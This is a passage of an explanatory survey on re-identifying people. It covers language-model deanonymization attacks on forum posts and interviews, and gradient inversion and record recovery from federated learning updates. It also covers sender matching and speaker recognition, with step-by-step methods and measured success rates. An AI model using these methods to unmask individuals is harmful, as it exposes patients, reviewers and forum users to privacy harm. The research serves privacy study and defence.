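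With two known ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. The original algorithm was right 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when the researchers set it to allow date errors as large as those in the test. With eight ratings, all three methods scored between 97% and 99%.

GPT-5 may have done better partly because it guessed more readily. The right record was always among the 1,000, and the test penalized a wrong answer no more than no answer, which put an algorithm that declines to answer when unsure at a disadvantage. The pool was also far smaller than the original file. But the test does show that an attacker no longer needs to know how to design the matching rule.

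Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, did away with the columns as well. Their attack works on ordinary writing, in four steps:

1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar summaries get similar lists, and retrieves the closest candidates.
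3. Reason. A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks one or none.
4. Calibrate. The attack attaches a confidence score to each match and discards those below a threshold.

The researchers tested the attack on 987 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and mixed them with about 89,000 others. When 99% of the reported matches had to be correct, the attack found 45.1% of the people, and a version of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1%. That version used only a list of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, so much of the gap probably comes from the extra information a language model can extract from the text.

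In a second test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's largest film forum and in at least one smaller one. They split each user's posts into two profiles, used a language model to turn the posts into lists of films with estimated ratings and dates, and tried to pair the profiles up again. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, they identified 8.5% of users overall. The share was 3.1% among users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% among those with ten or more.

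These Reddit rates are much lower than the 99% that Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained with eight ratings, even though the pool was about a fiftieth of the size. A model estimated the Reddit ratings from the tone of comments, and the two profiles came from separate conversations, whereas the Netflix simulations used slightly altered copies of the released record. The Reddit figures are probably the better guide for an attacker who works from casual remarks.

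### What it costs to gather the facts

Sweeney had to buy a voter list and later search a newspaper archive. A language model with web access can do this kind of work itself. Lermen and colleagues gave one summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again without names. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous.

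Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to re-identify scientists from redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published about how scientists use AI. Of 125 interviews, 24 mentioned published work. Li linked six of these to specific publications, and each link cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that it regarded the redaction as a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

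Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. With no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, the model named the right author for 55% of 15,000 reviews. Its accuracy depended on how much of the author's other writing had been in its training data. An attacker can therefore use such a model instead of searching for auxiliary information about people who have published a lot online. This method is much less useful against someone who has published almost nothing.

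False details provide some protection, but less than one might expect. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. When the researchers replaced identifying details with plausible false ones in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Several models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. The Netflix algorithm also tolerated wrong ratings, but it could not explain the errors.

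### How an attacker can tell that a match is right

A low price makes it practical to try to identify thousands of people, but an attacker still has to tell the correct names from the wrong ones. Li's system gave seven matches a confidence rating of "very high". Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six, but had no list of true identities to confirm them.

Wen and Li knew the true answers, so they could test whether a model's confidence ratings helped pick out its correct answers. Across six of their setups, 18% to 45% of the names proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models marked as high or very high confidence. But the same label was not equally reliable in every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names marked "very high" were correct 97% of the time, and those marked "high" only 44%. An attacker would need known cases to learn which labels to trust, and could collect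 them by the same method, from people who have already identified themselves.

Even a well-tested filter can mislead if the target is unlikely to be in the data. Lermen and colleagues write the share of reported matches that are correct as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of targets who are in the data. Of those targets, the attack matches a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. F is the share of absent targets for whom it reports a match. Suppose T is 50%, and W and F are both 1%. If every target is in the data, 98% of the reported matches are correct. If only one target in a hundred is, the same attack's reported matches are correct 33% of the time.

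Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, one of their attacks on Reddit users could find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. Their data cannot support this estimate, because it requires the attack to report a false match for no more than about one in a million targets without a match. They tested only 5,000 such targets, and even zero false matches among them would not establish an error rate that low.

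An attacker who knows that the target took part, as a cancer patient's colleague might, does not face this problem, because π is then 1. But all of these studies started from ratings, search histories or text. An attacker who has only a federated learning update must first recover something readable from it. This is easiest when the update shows which films a person rated, as updates to some recommendation models do.

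## Recovering records from an update and linking them to people

One way to identify a person from an update is to recover some of the data that produced it, then link those data to a name, as Sweeney did with hospital records and Narayanan and Shmatikov did with film ratings. Linking has worked many times. Success at recovering the data depends on the model, how many records went into the update and whether the server follows the protocol.

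### Film ratings in a recommender's updates

Many film recommenders use matrix factorisation. The model has a short list of numbers, u, for each user and another of the same length, v_j, for each film j. To predict a user's rating of a film, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is written ⟨u, v_j⟩. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave.

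Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, describe a federated version. The server holds the films' lists, while each user's device keeps the ratings and u. If the user gave film j the rating r_j, the model's error is e_j = r_j − ⟨u, v_j⟩, and the device sends

G_j = e_j u,

apart from constant factors and a term that the server can calculate and subtract. A film the user never rated has no error, so its entries are zero. (A rated film would also give zeros if the prediction were exactly right, but that almost never happens.) The update therefore lists the films the user has rated. *SecEmb* (2025) describes a way to make such systems cheaper to run that relies on the same fact, because most of what a device would send is zeros.

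The ratings take slightly more work. Every G_j is a multiple of the same list u, so the server knows u except for one unknown factor, c. Here is an invented user with lists of only two numbers:

| Film | Film's list v_j | What the device sends | Rating if u = c × (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 2/c + 3c |
| B | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5/c + 2.5c |
| C | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | not rated |

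Chai and colleagues prove that the server can find c once it has the user's next upload. The server knows how the device updates u between rounds, so the second set of gradients gives it another equation. *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) describes the same attack with the extra term included.

If people rate in whole stars, one upload may be enough. In the example, no positive c puts film A below 4.9 stars, and a negative c would make the rating negative, so A must have five stars. That leaves c = 1 or c = 2/3. With c = 2/3, film B would have 0.92 stars, which isn't a whole number, so c is 1 and the user gave B two stars.

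The server now has a list of films and star ratings with no name attached. Netflix published the same kind of data, but with the dates of the ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can usually identify a subscriber without the dates.

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization*, consider companies that train a recommender together. One company can subtract its own contribution from the shared model and work out the other's gradients. They conclude that when the companies have the same films but different customers, ratings leak but users' identities do not. This is true of the update alone, but leaked ratings can identify people when combined with other data. Researchers identified some subscribers in the de-identified Netflix file by comparing it with public film ratings.

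Both papers derive the attack mathematically, but neither measures how many ratings a server would recover from a working system. The algebra assumes that the server sees one user's gradients after a single training step. If the device takes several steps, u changes between them and the ratios are no longer exact, but the entries for unrated films stay at zero. To prevent the attack, Chai and colleagues encrypt the gradients so that the server can add them up without reading them.

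### Words and places

Language models leak in a similar way. Their first layer is usually a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and training on a message changes only the rows for the words in it. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested what an attacker can learn from this. The attacker is a participant who sees the combined change that the other participants made to the model. In the simplest experiments there is only one other participant, so the combined change is that participant's update.

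The non-zero rows show which words occurred but not their order. To test whether a text was in a batch, the attacker checks whether the batch contains all of its words. This never misses a text that was there, but it raises more false alarms as batches grow, because they contain more words. On Yelp reviews of doctors, 92% of the texts the attack flagged had been in the batch when batches held 32 reviews, and 62% when they held 512. The same test on people's visits to places in New York was 99% correct for batches of 100 people and 62% for batches of 2,000. The attacker could also tell from the words, almost without error, which kind of specialist the reviews were about.

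If a phone trains on months of messages before it sends an update, the update reveals the words from all of them together. Someone who sees the update can learn little about any one message from such a long list of words, but a surname or the name of a rare drug would still stand out.

Designers can make the attack less accurate by restricting the vocabulary to common words or places, but this can also make the model worse. With a vocabulary of 1,000 places instead of 30,000, the attack on location data was correct only 52% of the time, but the model, which was meant to predict people's gender from the places they visited, did no better than random guessing. For a text model trained on student reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the attack's precision from 94% to 82% and made the model only moderately worse.

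Melis and colleagues also inferred facts that do not have their own row. They computed example updates from batches with and without photos of a certain person, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They then applied it to the updates of a participant helping to train a gender-recognition model. The attack's score is the probability that it ranks a batch containing the person above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. For three of the five people tested, the score was above 0.8 even when half the photos in the batch showed other people. A similar attack on Yelp reviews recognised each of ten prolific reviewers with a score above 0.95, even when that reviewer had written only 30% of the batch.

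These attacks start from a named person, as Sweeney's search for Weld did. The attacker needs other photos of that person, or a good sample of their writing, before looking at any update.

### Dividing one gradient by another

A hospital model often takes a row of numbers about each patient and passes it to a fully connected layer, in which every unit, or neuron, receives every number. One neuron computes z = w·x + b, where x is the patient's record, w is the neuron's weights and b is an extra weight called the bias. The rest of the network turns z into a prediction with loss L.

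Let e be the rate at which the loss changes as z changes, which engineers call the error at that neuron. Raising the weight on the patient's age by a small amount raises z by that amount times the age. Raising the bias raises z by the amount itself. Therefore

∂L/∂w = e x and ∂L/∂b = e,

and dividing the first by the second gives x, the patient's record. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that an attacker can recover the input to any fully connected layer in this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The error must not be zero. If the layer comes later in the network, the division returns the record as the earlier layers have transformed it.

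Take an invented woman of 52 with postcode 02139, coded as x = (52, 1, 2139), and suppose the error is 0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (20.8, 0.4, 855.6) and a bias gradient of 0.4. Three divisions return 52, 1 and 2139. (Real systems rescale such fields and usually code postcodes as categories, but whoever designed the model knows how to reverse this.)

Now add a man of 30 with postcode 02141, coded as (30, 0, 2141), for whom the error is 0.1. The client sends the averages of the two patients' gradients:

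| | Age | Sex | Postcode | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's gradient | 20.8 | 0.4 | 855.6 | 0.4 |
| Man's gradient | 3.0 | 0 | 214.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, which the server receives | 11.9 | 0.2 | 534.85 | 0.25 |
| Average divided by its bias entry | 47.6 | 0.8 | 2139.4 | |

The result is 0.8 of the woman's record plus 0.2 of the man's. For any number of records, the division gives the mixture Σ α_j x_j, where α_j = e_j / Σ e_k. An attacker who rounded the result would search a voter list for a 48-year-old woman in postcode 02139, and might find one who had never been a patient.

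The record with the largest error has the most weight in the mixture, so patients the model predicts badly are more exposed than typical ones. An attacker may also be able to recover a single record exactly from some neurons. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which sets a neuron's output to zero for any record where z is negative. The neuron's error for that record is then also zero, so the record drops out of the mixture. If a neuron responds to only one patient in the batch, only that patient's record remains.

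An honest-but-curious server cannot arrange this, but it can compare the mixtures from thousands of neurons. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses the fact that each record contributes nothing to the gradient at about half the neurons. Many sets of records are consistent with the gradient, so the attack searches for the set in which about half of these contributions are zero. The experiments used small photographs and a fully connected network. With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer, the attack recovered all 100 batches of 150 photographs almost perfectly, but only 7% of batches of 210. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered all batches of 65 and none of 150.

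This is strong evidence that averaging over a batch does not necessarily hide the records in it. The evidence applies to a narrow class of models, though, because designers rarely use fully connected networks for photographs. The method also works only when the number of records in a batch is no larger than the number of values in each record. Each of these photographs has 3,072 values, but a hospital record with 20 fields would limit the attack to batches of at most 20 patients.

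Text is easier to recover in one respect, because only a limited number of words can come next. *SPEAR++* cites exact attacks on text that use the structure of the gradient to rule out wrong word sequences. A message recovered this way may include its writer's name or address, and then the attacker doesn't need a voter list to identify the writer.

### Guessing the data until the update matches

Most image models begin with layers that pass small filters over the picture, so a simple division doesn't return the picture. Attackers instead search for data that would have produced the update. The usual method of gradient inversion works like this:

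1. Start with a guess x′, often an image of random noise, and a guess at its label.
2. Calculate the gradient that the guess would produce. The server can do this because it knows the model's weights and the loss.
3. Measure the mismatch between that gradient and the client's real one.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and return to step 2, often thousands of times.

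The attacker looks for the input x′ that minimises d(∇L(x′), g), where L is the model's loss, g is the client's gradient and d measures the distance between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable high-resolution photographs in 2020 by comparing the gradients' directions and ignoring their lengths. Researchers have since argued about whether the attack works outside the laboratory. A Swedish regulator's concern about the attack counted against a hospital pilot.

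Valadi and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their study, conclude that recovering images from updates probably does not work against modern image models if the server is honest but curious. They gave the attacker several advantages, including one photograph per update, one training step and the correct label. Of five modern classifiers working on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and that was a rough outline and some colours. With two photographs in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was almost entirely noise. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way.

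Small design choices greatly affected how much the attack recovered. Two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, differ only in whether certain operations come before or after the filters. The attack recovered recognisable images from one version and nothing meaningful from the other. It completely recovered the images from both Swin-T and its successor after the researchers adapted these models to small pictures.

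The study has limits, most of which its authors state. It covers only images, and it leaves out malicious servers and attackers who use a second model, trained on similar pictures, to fill in detail. The researchers tried each setting on a single target image and judged success partly by eye. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company with an interest in the result. The team has published its code, so others can check the findings.

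Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with the same kind of server. They changed the search so that it compares only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, and checks the slope a little further ahead at each step to avoid overshooting.

They report image quality as PSNR, a measure of how closely the recovered pixels match the original image. In their experience, almost every image is recognisable above 20 and nothing useful remains below 10. Against ResNet10, a small network, with 16 images in a batch, their attack scored 23.4 on photographs of skin lesions and 18.4 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. With 64 images, the scores were 22.2 and 16.1. Each attack took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

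A client that takes several training steps before sending its update is harder to attack. In the hardest test Fan and colleagues ran without added defences, each client took 12 steps on batches of 16 tissue images, 192 images in all. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% of the images had been recovered, against 0.35% for an earlier attack. To score the attack, the researchers paired each original with the reconstruction most like it, which a real attacker couldn't do. The attack stopped working when the server could see only the sum of three clients' updates.

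### Why the two studies disagree

Fan and colleagues think that older attacks failed because they searched badly. A small network for reading handwritten digits has about 4.9 million weights, and an image of a digit has 784 pixels. The gradient therefore gives millions of equations for 784 unknowns, so two different images are very unlikely to satisfy them all. Valadi and colleagues think the gradient often doesn't expose enough information, because many images may match it almost equally well.

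Valadi and colleagues tested part of this. They drew a straight path from random noise to the true image and, at points along it, checked whether a step towards the true image reduced the mismatch more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. For the three object detectors, the best random step reduced it more 88% to 97% of the time. An attacker who starts from noise then has nothing to guide the search. This doesn't show that the information is missing, since a unique solution may exist where no gradual search would find it. With two other models, the step towards the true image nearly always reduced the mismatch more, yet the attack still failed.

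The studies also tested mostly different models, though both tried a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Fan and colleagues scored 15.6 on batches of 32 tissue images, good enough by their scale to recognise most of them, whereas Valadi and colleagues got noise from a single photograph. Valadi and colleagues made their own improvements to the older method of matching gradients but did not use Fan and colleagues' two changes, so the newer attack might succeed where theirs failed. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, may explain some of the remaining difference. Valadi and colleagues found that some models became vulnerable only when the clients used fixed values for the rescaling instead of calculating them from the current images.

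Testing Fan and colleagues' attack on Valadi and colleagues' models would do much to settle the question. Until someone does, a hospital that trains a small image model on few images per update should assume that some of those images can be recovered. *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data* (2024) reports that older attacks reconstructed about 50% of skin cancer images, 55% of chest X-rays and 75% of brain scans. The evidence for recovery is much weaker for a large modern model that trains on many photographs at once.

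### Servers that tamper with the model

A malicious server can choose model weights that separate the records a client's gradient would otherwise mix together. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that works on tables of numbers, the closest thing in federated learning to Sweeney's hospital file.

1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights w but a different bias. Each neuron then responds only to records for which w·x exceeds a certain threshold.
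2. It chooses the later weights so that it knows how strongly each neuron affects the output. After correcting for this, it subtracts the gradient of one neuron from that of the neighbour with the next threshold. Records that activate both cancel out, which leaves only the records between the two thresholds.
3. If nothing is left, no record lies there. Otherwise, the server divides that range more finely in the next round.
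4. It also changes the later weights between rounds, which changes the proportions in any mixture. If a range holds a single record, the new result is a multiple of the old one. If the server is still looking at a mixture, the two don't fit together.
5. Once it has isolated a record, it divides by the bias gradient, as in the example of the woman of 52.

Diana and colleagues tested this on American census records about people's incomes. One client trained on 2,048 records in a single step, and the server recovered all of them within 11 rounds. The server needed only the range of possible values for each field.

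The check in step 4 matters as much as the recovery, because a wrong row of numbers looks much like a right one, whereas a person can see whether a reconstructed X-ray makes sense. After four rounds, an earlier attack of the same kind had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart. The new attack produced no false records in this test. Diana and colleagues also describe an attack on tables that needs no tampering. It repeats the same search 10 to 30 times and treats the quarter of the fields that vary least as reliable. The resulting records are noisy and have gaps.

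The four main results differ in almost every condition that matters:

| Study | Server | Model | Data behind one update | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Honest but curious | Five modern image classifiers | 1 photograph | Part of the image from one model, almost nothing from four |
| Fan and colleagues | Honest but curious | ResNet10 | 192 tissue images in 12 steps | 20.4% of images, as judged by volunteers |
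| *SPEAR++* | Honest but curious | Fully connected, 4,000 neurons per layer | 150 or 210 small photographs | 100% of batches of 150, 7% of batches of 210 |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious | Fully connected, 1,000 neurons in the first layer | 2,048 income records | All records, over 11 rounds |

The last attack works only if the same client trains on the same records round after round. A hospital in a small federation may do that, but a phone that takes part once will not. The attack also requires clients to accept whatever weights the server sends.

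Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that clients can protect themselves by inspecting those weights. They reviewed the known ways of tampering and concluded that no attack can be both highly effective and well hidden in a realistic system. Some attacks insert an extra layer at the front of the network, but standard software either reports an error or ignores weights for a layer that the client's model doesn't have. Others set the filters to pass the image through unchanged, which a client can detect by checking whether one number in each filter is much larger than the rest. A third group makes one record's gradient much larger than the others, which a client can detect by comparing gradient sizes before sending anything.

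The hardest attack to detect, SEER, trains its harmful weights instead of setting them by hand, so they look natural. Wang and Li found that the attack depends on an older form of normalisation and on clients taking a single step. They also propose a statistical test that a client can run on the weights before training starts.

Their conclusion is reasonable for the attacks they studied, but Diana and colleagues have since published an attack designed to be less conspicuous, in which the weights of later layers can look realistic. All the neurons in its first layer still have identical weights, which no ordinary training would produce and a simple comparison would reveal. This protects patients only if the hospital's software makes the comparison, and Diana and colleagues assume that clients trust the server and do not check.

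### From a recovered record to a name

None of these attacks on images and tables identified anyone by name. Diana and colleagues stopped after recovering the income records, and Fan and colleagues stopped after recovering the pictures. An attacker would still have to link the records or pictures to people.

A record recovered from a model may contain less than the hospital's own file. The model might use age in years instead of a birth date, and no postcode. Golle found that very few people are unique by such basic details without an exact birth date. But a medical model also uses diagnoses, test results or treatments, and Yoo and colleagues showed that such details can identify a patient whose injuries were in the news. In a federation of hospitals, the attacker also learns from the sender's name where the patient was treated.

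Which linkage method can work depends on how accurately the records are recovered. Sweeney's join needs exact values, so it suits records from an attack like Diana and colleagues', which recovers them exactly and confirms that they are correct. Gradient inversion usually returns approximate data, and an age off by one year could make an exact join match the wrong person. Narayanan and Shmatikov's scoring method tolerates such errors, but only if the record has enough other details to compensate.

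In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) measured both how good reconstructed medical images look and whether they can be matched to originals. They simulated nine clients training on chest X-rays, eight with between 8 and 512 images each and one with a single image. To test matching, they adapted a measure from *See through Gradients* (2021). For each reconstruction, a program searched all 2,960 of the clients' images for the most similar one and counted a success if it came from the client under attack.

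The client with one image had a perfect score, even after the researchers added a fair amount of noise to its updates. The other clients' scores fell below 0.1 with much less noise, and their reconstructions were less like the originals than the average X-ray the attack had started from. Some looked like real X-rays but did not match any patient in the training data. A realistic image is therefore weak evidence that an attack has recovered somebody's data. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) uses a similar measure to test a defence on chest X-rays and photographs of the eye.

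This kind of matching links one image to another, but not to a name. It resembles an attack by someone who already has the patient's X-ray and would learn only that the hospital had used it for training. To name an unknown patient, the attacker would need a collection of scans labelled with names, or text on the image itself. One X-ray in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' paper has an invented name and date of birth printed on it. If a hospital left such details of real patients on its images, a sharp enough reconstruction would show the patient's name without any linkage.

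Melis and colleagues also distinguish learning a fact from knowing whom it concerns. When several participants' updates are combined, an attacker may discover that someone trained on photos of a certain person without knowing who did. The researchers write that tracing a leak to a participant generally requires auxiliary information suited to that leak. A list of the participants' friends might show which participant knows the person in the photos. If the photos first appear just after a new participant joins, the newcomer is the likely source. They add that a leaked location or medical condition can harm someone even if the attacker never traces it to a participant, since a set of locations may include a home address.

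Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives a rough estimate of the overall risk. If an attack recovers 20% of the records and the attacker can correctly name 30% of those, 6% of the patients are identified. This estimate may be too low for unusual patients. The records with the largest prediction errors contribute most to the gradient, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues suspect that such outliers produced some of their more recognisable reconstructions. A patient with a rare disease could easily have a large prediction error and also be recognisable to a neighbour.

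With phones, an attacker who can work out who sent an update may not need to recover any data.

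## Matching an update to its sender

An attacker can try to identify who sent an update without recovering the data behind it, by working out what a known person's updates look like and searching for them among the unnamed ones. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on photographs, blog posts and reviews. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that has some other data from each person, such as old uploads or public posts, but none of the data on the person's phone.

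### Making reference updates

The attack has four steps:

1. Gather known data for each person on a list of candidates.
2. Take the shared weights that the phones received and train on each candidate's known data exactly as a phone would. This produces updates whose sender the attacker knows.
3. Train a classifier on these reference updates. It takes an update and estimates how likely each candidate is to have sent it.
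4. Run the classifier on the nameless updates.

Step 2 turns a photo album into an update, so that the attacker can compare like with like.

The researchers simulated phones using real data from 53 photographers in PIPA and 327 in OpenImages (both collections of Flickr pictures), 55 bloggers, and 118 Yelp reviewers. They put half of each person's data on the simulated phone and gave the attacker the other half. In one version they split the data at random, and in another they gave the attacker the older half.

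They scored the attack by average precision. For each person, they ranked all the test updates by how strongly the classifier attributed them to that person. At each update the person had actually sent, they calculated what share of the updates up to and including that one came from the person, then averaged these shares. If someone sent two updates and these rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75 out of 100. Random ranking scores about 1.9 with 53 people and 0.3 with 327.

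| Data | People | What the shared model learns | Score, random split | Score, older known data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA photographs | 53 | to recognise 19 kinds of object | 91.0 (48 times chance) | 42.2 (22 times) |
| OpenImages photographs | 327 | to recognise 18 kinds of object | 53.7 (175 times) | 32.5 (106 times) |
| Blog posts | 55 | to predict the next word | 52.9 (29 times) | 44.8 (25 times) |
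| Yelp reviews | 118 | to predict the star rating | 23.5 (28 times) | 16.0 (19 times) |

OpenImages has the highest multiple of chance because a random guess among 327 people is rarely right, but the attack was more accurate on PIPA. With the random split, the classifier's first choice was correct for 84.7% of PIPA updates and 51.9% of OpenImages updates. With older known data, these figures fell to 40.0% and 31.9%.

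The scores with older data are a better guide to what a company could do with a customer's past uploads. PIPA's photographs have no exact dates, so the researchers kept whole albums together instead. The score fell by more than half, which suggests that the random split had often put pictures of the same occasion on both sides, and that part of the 91.0 probably came from recognising a particular wedding or holiday rather than a lasting habit.

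The attack works even with a simple classifier. A rule that looks up the ten most similar reference updates scored 46.0 on OpenImages with the random split. The attacker also needed only part of the update. For the photographs, the classifier used just the last layer, about 19,000 of the 3.2 million weights.

### Why uneven data identify people

Suppose a phone belonging to person k takes one training step. Its update is the average gradient over the examples on the phone, multiplied by −η. That average is a sum of three parts:

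g_k = ḡ + b_k + s_k.

Here ḡ is the average gradient over everybody's data, so it is the same for every phone. b_k is the shift due to the habits of the phone's owner, such as photographing a lot of cars. s_k is due to chance, because the phone holds only a sample of the pictures its owner might have taken.

The attacker's reference for the same person contains the same ḡ and b_k but a different s_k, because it comes from different pictures. Only b_k makes the reference more similar to that person's real update than to anyone else's. The attack therefore works when people's habits differ enough to stand out from chance variation and each person's habits stay much the same.

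Orekondy and colleagues checked this with a control in which they replaced every example on each phone with one drawn at random from everyone's data, which removes b_k. On PIPA, the attack's performance fell from 48 times chance to about 1.5 times. This shows that the attack depends on differences between people's data and not on some quirk of the simulated phones.

Uneven data therefore make a person's updates distinctive, as sparsity made their film ratings distinctive. Most updates are not mostly blank like a Netflix record, since training changes nearly all the weights. But each person's data shift the weights in a slightly different direction from the average, and with thousands of weights, two people's data are unlikely to shift them in the same way.

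Two of the PIPA photographers show the effect of stable habits. One often photographed scenes with ties, televisions and laptops, and the updates from both the known and the private pictures changed the weights for those objects most. The attack recognised this person's updates perfectly. The other's known pictures tended to show cars and cups, while the private ones tended to show chairs, ties and umbrellas, and that person's score was only 16.

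More data on each phone makes individual photographs harder to recover from the update but should make the sender easier to recognise, because the chance part s_k shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples while b_k stays the same size. Relying on large batches to defeat gradient inversion may therefore make matching easier. Designers can't even out the data across phones either, because that would mean moving people's data between them, which federated learning is designed to avoid.

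### What the attacker has to know

In the main experiments, the attacker had hundreds of photographs from each person. With only one known photograph from each, the PIPA score was still 13.4, about seven times chance. On OpenImages, doubling the examples per person from 16 to 32 raised the score by 67%. Bloggers were harder to recognise than photographers. To reach a score of 20, the attacker needed about five times as many examples from each blogger as from each PIPA photographer.

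The attacker in these tests also had known data for every participant. A company would more likely face a mixture of people it knows and strangers, so the researchers added a category for unknown senders and trained it on people outside the test. The attack still beat chance at every mixture they tried. On PIPA, as the share of known people rose, the score fell from 67 to 43 because the classifier had more people to choose from, but relative to chance it rose from 3 times to 14 times. These scores don't measure how often the classifier would attribute a stranger's update to a known person. With phones, most senders would be strangers, so that error rate would determine whether the matches were usable.

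The attacker's information may also be of a different kind from the data on the phone. The researchers tested whether text could identify someone who trains on photographs. They gave a matching program 10,000 pairs of an update and a text description, half of them from the same person, and it scored 76.3, where guessing would score 50. But the text was captions that software had written for the person's known photographs. A person's own writing, such as a post about work, would usually reveal much less about what they photograph.

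An attacker can also search for a type of person without a list of names. Orekondy and colleagues computed reference updates from pictures of handguns or guitars and looked for phones that sent similar updates. The attack found people who photographed these objects, though a search for dumbbells also returned someone who photographed bicycles. The attacker then knows which phone to investigate, but not who owns it.

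Melis and colleagues had shown that an attacker can also use these updates to infer traits of the people in the photographs. A single classifier can infer both a sensitive trait and the name of the sender. A classifier trained only to name the sender was right 87.6% of the time. Training it to infer the age of the people in the pictures as well raised its accuracy on the sender to 90.9%, and its accuracy on age rose from 89.1% to 90.8%.

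### Recognising speakers

Voices differ from person to person even more than photo albums do, and companies use recordings from phones to improve speech recognition. In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could tell that two speech models came from the same speaker. They adapted a copy of one shared model to each speaker, using about four minutes of speech from TED talks. For most speakers they did this twice, with different recordings, so that the attack had same-speaker pairs to find.

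Their simpler attack compares how the models behave, without comparing their weights directly:

1. Play the same half hour of speech by unrelated people to the shared model and to a speaker's adapted model.
2. At one layer, record how far the adapted model's outputs differ from the shared model's at each moment.
3. Summarise these differences by their average and their spread.
4. Do the same for another adapted model. If the two summaries are close enough, conclude that the same person produced both models.

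The researchers reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. On 634 speakers, it was 0.86% at the first layer. A second attack, which used a neural network to make the comparison, had a rate of 1.94% at the fifth layer.

The error rate of 0.86% applies to each pair of models compared, so the number of false matches grows with the number of candidates. An attacker who compared one known speaker with all 634 at that threshold would accept about five wrong speakers (633 × 0.0086) along with the right one. Among 100,000 phones, there would be about 860 wrong matches. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more of the right ones, and taking only the closest match would sometimes pick the wrong person.

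The setting also favoured the attacker. The models' input included a numerical summary of each speaker's voice, which Tomashenko and colleagues suggest may explain why the first layer revealed so much. All the adapted models started from the same version of the shared model, whereas in real training that model changes every round.

*Federated Learning for ASR Based on Wav2vec 2.0* (Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, addressed both points. It simulated a full training run with 1,943 speakers, 20 of whom took part in each round, and used a model that works from raw sound. The attacker took the current shared model, trained it on about five minutes of known speech and compared the result with each update. In the five layers the paper highlights, the equal error rate ranged from 5% to 20% depending on the round, and the attack generally became less accurate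 as training went on.

This is probably the more realistic estimate. If the rate is 10% and the attacker knows that a certain person took part in a round, about two of the other 19 speakers would also pass as matches, leaving about three candidates out of 20. An attacker who didn't know the round would also accept false matches in many rounds where the person was absent.

Personal traits inferred from an update can narrow the list further. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, looked for gender, age, accent, emotion and dysarthria, a speech disorder, in changes to the weights of three widely used speech models. They could reliably infer accents from all three. Traits that were rare or missing in the models' original training data leaked more. An accent works as a quasi-identifier, narrowing the list without identifying anyone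 by itself. If one speaker in 50 has a certain accent and one in 200 has dysarthria, and the two are unrelated, one in 10,000 has both.

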